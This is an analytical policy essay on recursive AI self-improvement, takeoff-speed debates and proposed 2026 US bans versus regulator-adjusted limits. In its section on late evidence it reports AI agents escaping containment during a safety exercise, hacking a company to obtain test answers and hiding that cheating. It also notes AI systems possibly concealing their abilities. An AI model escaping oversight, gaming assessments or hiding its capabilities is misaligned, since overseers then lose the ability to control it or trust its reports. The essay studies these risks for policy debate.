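# How beliefs about takeoff speed decide between bans and graduated limits on AI self-improvement

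## Takeoff speed and the two kinds of limit

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next ones. It is "full" when no human takes part. AI companies already use their systems this way to a limited extent, and some researchers and campaigners want governments to restrict the practice before it goes further. Some of them want a prohibition that lawmakers fix in advance, while others want a limit that a regulator can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in. This disagreement usually reflects different beliefs about takeoff speed, which is how much calendar time would pass between AI that can do most AI research and AI far beyond human ability. People who expect this to take a few months tend to want different rules from people who expect it to take ten years.

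### How AI systems take part in building AI

To build a large AI model, researchers collect and clean training data, design the model and its training algorithm, write the code, test ideas in small experiments and then launch one long training run on a great many chips. Afterwards they refine the model with further, cheaper training. AI systems now do part of the work at several of these stages. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives examples from the past decade. In 2016 Andrychowicz and colleagues used AI to find better optimisation algorithms, which adjust a model's internal numbers during training. In 2022 Fawzi and colleagues used it to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, an operation repeated throughout training. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described AI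 helping to write the code for new AI systems, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy had AI run experiments that improved an AI system step by step.

Forethought calls these minor examples. People still set the problem and decided what to do with the answer. Full recursive self-improvement would require AI to do that work too. It would have to propose ideas, design and interpret experiments, design and train its successor, and give that successor the same job.

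The gap between partial and full automation is larger than it looks. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a LessWrong essay whose author doubts that a runaway loop is coming soon, roughly estimates the gains from each. If AI can do half the tasks in AI research, the human staff can concentrate on the other half, which is loosely like doubling the staff. If AI can do nine-tenths, the gain is about tenfold. Once AI can do everything, the number of researchers depends on how many copies of the AI the available chips can run, and the essay guesses at a hundredfold gain. Those chips could run many copies, because training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, according to *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). The LessWrong calculation is generous, since it assumes that people move to the remaining tasks without friction.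 The essay also notes that a hundredfold workforce would still have to share the same chips for its experiments.

### Takeoff speed is separate from timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when AI that can do most AI research will arrive. Takeoff speed is how fast AI improves after that, and a person can combine any timeline with any speed. Someone may expect automated researchers within two years and slow progress from then on. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lays out the case for hoping for this combination, which it associates with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) One of its arguments is that time during takeoff is more useful than time before it, because people can then work with the systems they need to understand. Someone else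 may expect present methods to stall for twenty years, and the eventual breakthrough to take AI from human-level research to far beyond it in weeks.

The usual terms make it easy to confuse the speed of takeoff with its timing. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that readers will predictably take "slow takeoff" to mean that AI is a long way off, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

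Writers also measure takeoff speed in different ways. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes how fast AI abilities improve from how fast AI's effect on the world grows. Tom Davidson, who built a model of takeoff around the computing power that goes into AI, measures the time from when AI can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to when it can do all of them. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports his estimate as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, and compares the path to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 2023 survey in which 53% of the machine-learning researchers surveyed gave at least even odds to progress becoming more than ten times faster in under five years.

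For rules on AI research, the relevant takeoff speed is how fast AI abilities grow, not how fast the economy does. A rule meant to prevent a dangerous system has to take effect before anyone builds it, and the wider economy may still look ordinary at that point.

### From Good's argument to the dispute over a sudden takeoff

The idea that AI could feed its own progress goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later authors usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good opened the essay by claiming that human survival depends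 on building the machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations sometimes omit this condition, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes it in full.

Good's argument implies that AI would become more capable, but not how fast. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, exchanged essays that were largely about the speed. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventions building on one another over decades. Yudkowsky expected a rapid jump to superintelligence once researchers had built something like a human mind, taking anywhere from a few hours to a few years depending on when one starts counting.

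Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over the gradualist side with his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. World output now grows roughly 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. Christiano's slow takeoff therefore includes growth more than six times as fast as today's before growth becomes much faster. He described the opposing view as a jump from 3% growth to 3,000% without passing through 30%.

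His argument starts with the observation that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the economy, because developers try to make each system as useful as they can and do not pass up large gains. Similarly, AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, and will already have sped up AI progress.

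In his reply to the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky agreed that precursors always exist but denied that they have nearly the same effect. He wrote that the first nuclear reactor had an almost-critical precursor about an hour earlier, and that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but nothing like a tenth of the human effect on the planet. He also expected the economy to be a poor guide to AI progress, since regulators would keep useful AI out of cars and medicine for years, and an AI that understood its position might hide its abilities. His central forecast was ordinary economic growth of about 5%, with no boom, until AI kills everyone.

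Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for making technology, so a small change could release a large unused ability, whereas companies do select AI for making technology. This is a good reply, but it does not address Yudkowsky's separate point about regulation and concealment. Even if AI abilities rise smoothly, the evidence available to outsiders may not rise smoothly.

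Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano was certain. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay that summarises their dispute, reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. A policymaker who shares his view still has to plan for a fast takeoff, even while thinking it unlikely.

### The software loop and the two slower ones

I. J. Good wrote of machines designing machines, but AI depends on software, chip design and chip manufacturing, and AI could speed up each. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, therefore describes three feedback loops.

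In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data, code and the refinements developers add after training. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of firms such as NVIDIA (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them). In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

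Every loop has a delay between an improvement and the point when the improved AI can start on the next one. For software, the main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Refinements after training take much less time. Chip improvements take longer because the chips have to be manufactured. Existing factories need many months to adopt a better design and print enough new chips to matter, and new factories take years to build. These delays might shrink as AI speeds up the work, but software would probably still have the shortest delay and new factories the longest.

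The authors have other reasons to expect AI to take over the software work first. AI companies can see their own researchers' workflows and can generate the data needed to automate them. Chip engineers often pass their knowledge from master to apprentice inside other firms, and their physical experiments give slower feedback.

Researchers call the software loop a software-only feedback loop when it runs on a fixed stock of chips, and a software intelligence explosion if it then accelerates sharply. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains that this case gets so much attention because a hardware shortage cannot slow a loop that needs no new hardware, and dangerous abilities may emerge before the world is ready for them.

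Whether a loop with a short delay accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, written r, which is the number of times the effective research workforce doubles for each doubling of research effort. After full automation, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50%, compared with 65% for chip technology alone and 80% for chip production alone. They call these estimates very rough, and the estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation or war. On these estimates, the software loop, which has the shortest delay, is also the least likely to sustain itself.

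The paper therefore takes gradual outcomes seriously. In one of its scenarios, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate, and progress from the full set of loops starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later. In another, a burst of software progress fizzles out, followed by slower growth through chips and factories. A software explosion could happen inside one company's existing data centres, most likely in the United States. Growth through chips would involve suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and policymakers would see it in new equipment and buildings.

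### A bright line and a graduated limit

A bright line is a prohibition that lawmakers fix in advance and that applies without case-by-case judgment. A graduated limit is a cap or condition that a regulator can tighten or loosen as evidence arrives. Tarn, an invented company that illustrates both, runs thousands of AI agents in its research department.

Suppose a bright line forbids any AI system at Tarn from launching or altering the training run of a model meant to be more capable than itself. An inspector with access to Tarn's logs only has to determine whether this has happened. The ban applies even if Tarn's safety results are excellent.

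Now suppose Tarn faces a graduated limit instead. Its agents may use up to 20% of the company's research computing for work on the next model, and a regulator reviews this limit every three months. The regulator raises it to 30% if Tarn passes an audit of its safeguards, and cuts it to 10% if the acceleration factor goes above 2. The acceleration factor is the current pace of AI progress divided by its pace in an earlier reference period.

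If the agents find a training method that halves the cost of the next model, under the bright line they can describe it, but human engineers have to build it into the run. That may delay Tarn by several weeks even if the method is harmless. Under the cap the agents can apply the method immediately, and the regulator sees the effect at the next review. Tarn produces about one new model per review with a three-month training cycle, and would produce about three if the cycle shrank to one month.

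Either form can be strict or lenient. A regulator could set the cap at zero, and lawmakers could draw a bright line so far out that no company comes near it for years. The forms differ in when someone makes the decision and how easily it can be changed afterwards. Forethought's 2026 paper lists restrictions that fall between the two, including careful monitoring, enforced pauses when AI reaches certain capability levels, bans on particular approaches to self-improvement, and speed limits on the gain in capability per month. A speed limit slows the loop without forbidding it, as would a waiting period before a new model may work on its successor.

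Many people think takeoff speed determines which rule to adopt. Their reasoning compares warning time with response time. Warning time is the calendar time between the first reliable sign of a fast self-improvement loop and the capability the rule is meant to prevent. Response time is how long a government or company needs to notice the sign, decide and put a limit into effect. If takeoff is fast, the argument goes, warning time will be shorter than response time, so a limit that waits for evidence will come too late and a prohibition must already be in force. If takeoff is slow, evidence will arrive in time to use, and an early prohibition will forbid harmless work and miss unforeseen dangers. Hastings-Woodhouse makes the first half of this argument when she warns that guardrails that might work in a slow takeoff may be obsolete in an explosion. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* draws a similar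 contrast between putting effort into technical preparation in advance if takeoff is fast and into the capacity to steer governments and companies if it is slow.

A belief about takeoff speed may not settle the choice between a ban and graduated limits. A takeoff that lasts years could still give little warning if the early signs stay inside companies or if AI systems conceal what they can do. Lawmakers may be unable to pass a ban before there is evidence to persuade them. Regulators could also write graduated limits that tighten automatically, which would make the response faster than the case for an early ban assumes.

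## The case for an early ban if progress could explode

In the autumn of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Ro Khanna proposed federal bans on superintelligence and on AI that improves itself. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, want similar restrictions. Together, these advocates argue that a self-improvement loop could compress years of progress into months, and that the clearest evidence of it would arrive when little time was left to act. People who lost control of the resulting AI might never regain it. The advocates also argue that officials managing an adjustable cap would lag behind events and face commercial pressure, and that a ban would cause the least disruption before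 the loop starts, because nobody yet depends on what it would prohibit.

### Years of progress in months

In a self-sustaining loop, each improvement shortens the wait for the next. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months and each later doubling takes four-fifths as long as the one before. (These numbers are invented, but an r of about 1.5 would give roughly this pattern.) The first five doublings take about 20 months, and the next five take less than seven. At the original pace, all ten would take five years.

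In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, says research gets faster as AI does more of it, "because AI operates just much, much more quickly than the humans do". He cites Anthropic's figures, which show Claude leading 26% of the company's model research under human supervision, and sees the work moving closer to full autonomy. This is a good reason to think that automation speeds up research, but it does not establish that each doubling will be shorter than the last. Fast researchers can still run out of easy discoveries, in which case r is below 1 and the burst fades.

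John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is more cautious in the same article. He says that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, and that experiments in which AI trains better AI have produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Aguirre thinks companies are now much closer to the big leaps.

If the rest of the argument for a ban holds, even Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff is a large chance of disaster, so advocates do not have to show that a fast takeoff is more likely than not.

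### Clear evidence comes late

In the invented example, a regulator who waited for five doublings before trusting the trend would have less than seven months until the next five were complete. Real evidence would be noisier, and companies would hold most of it.

A recent case gives some idea of the delay in detecting an acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its main estimate, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, is that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The faster pace dates from about October 2025, so outside investigators documented it roughly a year after it began. According to the newsletter, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.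 The acceleration became clear only when METR included Anthropic's unreleased models, so an observer who looked only at released models could still have argued that the rate of progress had barely changed. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

This case only partly supports the advocates. A doubling of pace is far from an explosion. Outsiders also had some warning, although they depended on Anthropic for it, because the company had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speedup about six weeks earlier.

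AI systems could also hide the signs of faster progress. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, and agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to conceal their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, adds that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. OpenAI had direct access to its own systems, and an outside regulator would probably have taken longer. However, a company would find it harder to hide a tenfold research speedup than a break-in, because the speedup would produce a string of much better models.

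### Losing control may be permanent

Governments can often regulate late because they can withdraw a drug or ground an aircraft after the harm appears. Advocates of an early ban think that AI far more capable than people might prevent such corrections, so later rules would not help. Some people inside the AI companies share this fear. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was less certain of disaster, but said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

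The argument depends most on this claim, which is not about takeoff speed. If people lose control of AI after ten years of gradual progress, they may find it just as hard to regain as after ten months. Speed matters because a fast loop gives researchers less time to learn how to control the systems they build. Someone who thinks control is easy could expect explosive progress and still see no need for a ban.

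The evidence that a loss of control would be permanent is also indirect. The July incident showed that agents can leave a test environment and hide what they do, but not that people could never stop them. Sanders and Casar themselves seem to expect that people could sometimes stop a superintelligence, because their bill would put a federal agency in charge of destroying any that someone built. The agency could do this only if it found the system while people could still switch it off.

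### Who would set an adjustable limit

If one mistake could be permanent, a regulator who adjusts a cap every few months has to get it right each time. Advocates of an early ban doubt that regulators would know enough to do so. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that judging models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. They fear that companies would keep acting dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams reports.

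Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also doubts that officials know enough about AI, but he sees this as a reason not to regulate it. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reports him as saying that federal regulation makes little sense because Congress is less qualified than the people building the technology. Supporters of a ban would answer that regulators who cannot judge each model need a rule that doesn't require them to.

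They also worry about commercial pressure. Sanders's office lists promises by Meta and OpenAI to stop development, and by Anthropic to pause or delay new models, if the technology outran their safeguards. It says that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour these promises. Anthropic has since delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself, and Casar objects to this sort of arrangement. In Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he says that voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

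Companies can also influence the law. Charlie Bullock, of the policy organisation LawAI, complained that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and barred the government from blocking dangerous models unless catastrophic harm was imminent. Andrew Yoon, of the safety nonprofit CivAI, said that Amodei's newer proposals, which include a waiting period before a powerful model may help build its successor, would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

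These objections are strong against limits that companies set for themselves but weaker against an independent regulator with legal powers and its own inspectors, which would still need to know what to measure.

### A line is cheapest before anyone needs to cross it

If lawmakers ban AI-run research after a company has hired, spent and planned around its AI agents, the company has to dismantle something that works, whereas an earlier ban only makes it change its plans. Khanna, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, makes this point about AI that trains itself without people. In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he concedes that nobody has this capability yet and argues that "we shouldn't get to the point" where someone does. Abdul El-Sayed, who proposed a ban while running for the Senate in Michigan, warned in Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to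 Get AI Development 'Under Control'* that governments might wait until they were unable to act.

This reasoning applies much better to full recursive self-improvement than to AI assistance. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the company's use of AI in research, so a ban on all AI help would already slow that research considerably. A ban on self-improvement without human involvement would not yet interrupt anyone's work. It would still cost investors money, because, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out, AI companies' valuations depend on expectations of further breakthroughs. Companies therefore have reason to oppose such a ban long before they can build what it prohibits.

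### What each proposal would forbid

The proposals differ in what they would ban and for how long. Some would ban using AI to improve AI, while others would ban AI above a certain level of ability, no matter who develops it.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced an early version of the first kind. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and help. This red line has no end date, but it allows self-improvement that people approve and assist, so a company could comply while its agents did most of the work. The scientists said they were concerned about misuse and loss of control as AI approaches or passes human intelligence,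 and they did not base the red line on a prediction of a fast takeoff.

MIRI's researchers went further in a draft international agreement of November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The restrictions would last until AI development could proceed without the risk of extinction, geopolitical instability or misuse. Like the Beijing scientists' reasons, these would hold even without a fast takeoff. But the software loop helps explain why the agreement covers research as well as training. Better algorithms allow developers to build the same AI with less computing power, so a cap on training alone would gradually stop working.

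The Future of Life Institute asked for something milder in September 2026. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Mark Brakel, the institute's policy director, backed a call by Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, for countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately "until the research to make it safe has been done" (Brakel, 2026). The limit would be conditional, and Brakel did not say how strict it should be. He also wanted more investment in technology for verifying how countries use AI hardware, which a future agreement between the United States and China would need. He cited increasingly severe incidents and the failure of companies to police themselves, but did not make Aguirre's argument about the speed of the loop.

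Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act is closer to a bright line. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes it from a summary Khanna gave CNBC, not from the bill itself. The act would ban recursively self-improving models, and also models that rewrite their main goals, or the controls that contain them and shut them down, without human involvement. Both bans would last until the government had safeguards in place and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside every leading AI company would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards, shutdown controls, logs or containment systems would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system.

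Khanna's main reasons are loss of control, misuse and a "civilizational extinction risk". At a hearing in December, covered in EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*, he also called the next two years decisive and said AGI might exist by the end of the next Congress. This claim is about timelines rather than takeoff speed, but it gives Congress a reason to start work now. Khanna restated his principles for a US–China treaty, which include global pauses on recursive self-improvement and AGI, and admitted that a comprehensive treaty would not come soon.

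Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that developers could easily modify to reach the human level also counts. Because matching human performance is enough, the permanent ban begins near what most researchers call AGI. It would therefore apply at the start of a takeoff, before a regulator had to measure how fast AI was improving.

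The bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The last of these comes closest to a direct ban on self-improvement. Penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

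The temporary pause covers much more ordinary work. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the House bill's threshold as at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, which the head of the new department would adjust each year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, or deploy one that was not already public. This would halt the training of larger successors, whether people or AI had designed them. Companies could apparently still use their released models to look for better algorithms in small experiments, and save the results until the pause ended. MIRI's prohibition on research would close this gap, and the precursor ban might partly close it.

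The sponsors mainly cite recent escapes, broken promises and the danger of machines that people cannot control. Casar does mention speed, saying it took only four years to get from the first ChatGPT to models too powerful to control properly, but he is describing past progress and does not predict that AI research will accelerate itself.

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. Both went to committee, and neither had become law by December. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, in Tom's Guide, names the Trump administration's emphasis on AI development and American competitiveness as one of the bill's biggest obstacles. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders plans to reintroduce his when the new one convenes in January.

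Both bills rely on the kind of official whom supporters of a ban distrust. A federal agency would decide when Khanna's ban no longer applied, and the head of the new department would write the rules that ended the Sanders–Casar pause. Companies could lobby for early approval under either bill. But unlike with an adjustable cap, self-improvement, or the training of large models, would remain illegal while officials decided.

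### When a ban comes too early

An early ban might forbid something harmless. If the software loop would have faded by itself, a ban would delay useful research and prevent nothing. Even some allies of the sponsors are wary. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". (Others object that a statute cannot define self-improvement precisely enough, which would be a problem at any date.)

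The advocates reply that an unnecessary ban would do much less harm than waiting too long. Congress can repeal a ban after the country loses some years of faster progress, but if it waits too long to pass one, it may never get another chance. Casar adds that his bill would leave many AI systems alone, and he remains enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs.

A calculation shows how this reply depends on takeoff speed. Let C be the extra loss from an early ban compared with a graduated limit, and L the loss if people permanently lose control. Let p be the probability that an unrestricted loop would lead to that loss of control, and q the probability that a graduated limit would prevent it in time. If the ban works, it is worthwhile when p × (1 − q) × L is greater than C. Suppose L is 100 times C. If a graduated limit would always come too late, the ban is worthwhile once p exceeds 1%. If the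 graduated limit would work nine times out of ten, p has to exceed 10%. People who expect a fast takeoff usually think q is low, so they can support a ban even when they consider disaster unlikely.

The calculation is only as reliable as the estimates of C and L. An American ban could also cause an irreversible loss if another government then built powerful AI first. Amodei opposes a pause partly for this reason, and Khanna himself warns that Chinese surveillance would become the global norm if the United States lost the race. Advocates of a ban propose treaties to prevent this, and both bills direct the government to seek international agreements, but a domestic ban could take effect years before a treaty.

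C could also grow after the ban passed. The Sanders–Casar pause ends only when the new department is fully staffed and has written its rules, so a president could prolong the pause for years by not filling the department's posts, regardless of what researchers learned about the danger.

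## The case for adjustable limits if progress stays gradual

Supporters of adjustable limits think an early ban gives up a great deal to prevent dangers that regulators could see coming. If AI improves in small steps, people can examine each new system before the next one exists, and each system's first failures will probably do limited damage. Companies and officials can learn from those failures and tighten the limits when the evidence justifies it. A ban would hold back medical and scientific work and some AI safety research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, has made one of the fullest recent arguments for this view. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with older technologies.

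### What regulators could learn from steady progress

An adjustable cap works best when this year's systems are a good guide to next year's. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the writer Ramez Naam's reasons for expecting this. He argues that AI can still automate only short stretches of research, and that each further speedup will require many more chips and much more money than the last.

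*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment that points to the same conclusion. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers and asked the people who wrote the papers to grade the results. The agents handled the engineering, but they made poor use of feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. Salvaggio's explanation is that recent gains come largely from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, and that choosing a good research question is a different kind of task.

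The evidence is thin because the experiment covered only two papers. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cite a result that seems to contradict the experiment. Anthropic's models spent five to seven days proposing and testing ideas on an open problem in AI safety and achieved a 97% performance improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But that problem came with a numerical score, so the result also fits Salvaggio's explanation.

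If progress stays steady, step-by-step regulation would probably work best in cybersecurity. A new model that finds flaws in software can help developers repair them before attackers have a similar model. Fist and Khan mention a US government programme that gives early access for 30 days, and officials could lengthen this head start if repairs were taking too long.

Biology is a much harder case for adjustable limits. Fist and Khan point to research in which current models designed working viral genomes, and they note that protective equipment and other defences may not be ready in time. If they aren't, the first serious failure could be a pandemic. Whether harms appear while they are still small therefore depends on the kind of harm as well as the speed of progress.

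Regulators also need a principle for adjusting the cap. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that AI development should move as quickly as confidence in safety allows. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he thinks companies' voluntary safety frameworks may have to become mandatory standards, possibly with outside auditors. Pachocki's principle doesn't specify who must be confident, and a company with a product to sell may be easier to convince than an independent inspector.

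Ball wrote in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026) that automated research might bring noticeably better models every month or two, or superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years. He thought this uncertainty was the most important fact for policymakers. He opposed detailed safety standards at that stage because he doubted officials could design good ones, and he wanted them to start by checking whether companies keep the promises they already make. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but neither law provides a way to verify that developers follow their own plans. Ball compared this to requiring Walmart to publish its accounts in a world without auditors.

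He proposed private verification bodies under federal oversight and noted that financial auditors charge public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. He said the main dangers were that the industry might capture the verifiers and that the checks might turn into box-ticking.

### Weak and strong recursion

Ball's "Iron Makes Iron" appeared in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in November 2026, shortly after METR published its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. Some safety advocates had said the news made them feel physically ill. Ball writes for himself, not OpenAI, although OpenAI would benefit from the policy he prefers. Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* introduces him as the main staff drafter of the US government's AI Action Plan.

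The essay distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Metalsmiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers use software to write software. Ball considers this the historical norm and a major source of technological progress. In strong recursion, a technology autonomously plans and develops its successor. As far as he knows, this has never happened. He argues that even people don't do this, because each generation passes on more knowledge but does not design better brains for its children.

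Ball sees plenty of evidence that weak recursion is happening in AI and almost none for strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects human researchers usually specify them, guided by goals that managers set. He adds that Anthropic's AI research relies on a rapidly growing supply of computing power, so the money the company can raise limits how far the process can go.

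He does want some firm rules. He thinks it would be a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors without practical human oversight, and he supports laws to prevent this worldwide. He also accepts that weak recursion could produce faster progress over the next year or so than anyone has yet seen, and with it greater risks in cryptography, biomedicine and chemistry. He would therefore require the largest companies to:

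- embed outside evaluators in their development teams
- report worrying incidents, even harmless ones
- maintain rigorous cybersecurity
- publish their safety practices and submit to audits of them

In February he had opposed cybersecurity rules for AI companies for the time being, so the list of rules he would accept grew within nine months.

Ball opposes a ban on using AI to make better AI because the same abilities have good and bad uses. AI that is better at designing chemicals could yield new materials, and better synthetic biology could transform medicine. A software flaw that AI discovers already existed, and a hostile government may already know about it. He also points out that every leading company relies on AI for safety work, such as monitoring other AI systems and studying how models work internally. He worries that the AI safety movement could follow the same path as the climate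 movement, which in his view drifted from cutting emissions to opposing growth.

The point about safety work is strong, and the Anthropic experiment supports it. But Ball concedes that some of this research also makes AI more capable, so lawmakers could not easily exempt it from a ban. His argument about medicine and materials is weaker. Fist and Khan think a temporary limit on automated AI research need not slow innovation overall, because companies could move staff and chips to applied tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

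The comparison with iron is the weakest part of the case. People did the smelting, so their skill and labour continued to limit how fast ironmaking improved. AI increasingly supplies the labour that limits AI progress, so earlier cases of weak recursion are poor evidence of what happens when most of that labour is automatic. Ball's position depends on people remaining in charge rather than on slow progress, since he expects that weak recursion could be very fast. Human control would not reassure someone who worries that defences against engineered viruses will take too long, because progress could outpace those defences even with a human manager setting the goals.

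Ball and some advocates of a ban might still agree on a law. If Khanna's bill defined recursively self-improving models as those capable of strong recursion, it would forbid roughly what Ball wants to prevent. If the definition covered weak recursion, it would outlaw the ordinary work of every AI company.

### Where assistance ends and self-improvement begins

AI companies do not agree on a definition of self-improvement. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that some count any feedback from AI on improving a model, while others count only fully autonomous work. Anthropic is in the second group, and *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) quotes its definition, an "AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". A company might easily avoid a ban that used this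 wording by keeping one employee to approve everything.

Current practice already falls between the two definitions. An OpenAI employee said the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running experiments that people direct (Scribner 2026, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*). Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors (RAND 2026, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*).

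But "direct" can mean different things. Suppose an engineer at Tarn, the invented company, tells the agents to make the next model 10% cheaper to train, then approves their method a week later after reading a one-page summary. Another engineer gives the same instruction, but tests the agents' methods herself and sometimes rejects them. In both cases, Tarn's records would show a human instruction and a human signature. Ball wants human control "not just in name but in actual fact", so an inspector would need a way to tell the two engineers apart.

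Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, raises a related problem in the Harvard Gazette interview. Someone has to decide what counts as a "better" AI, and a company might ask each new system to refine that definition. Tarn's staff could then approve every change while the AI gradually altered the standard they used to judge those changes.

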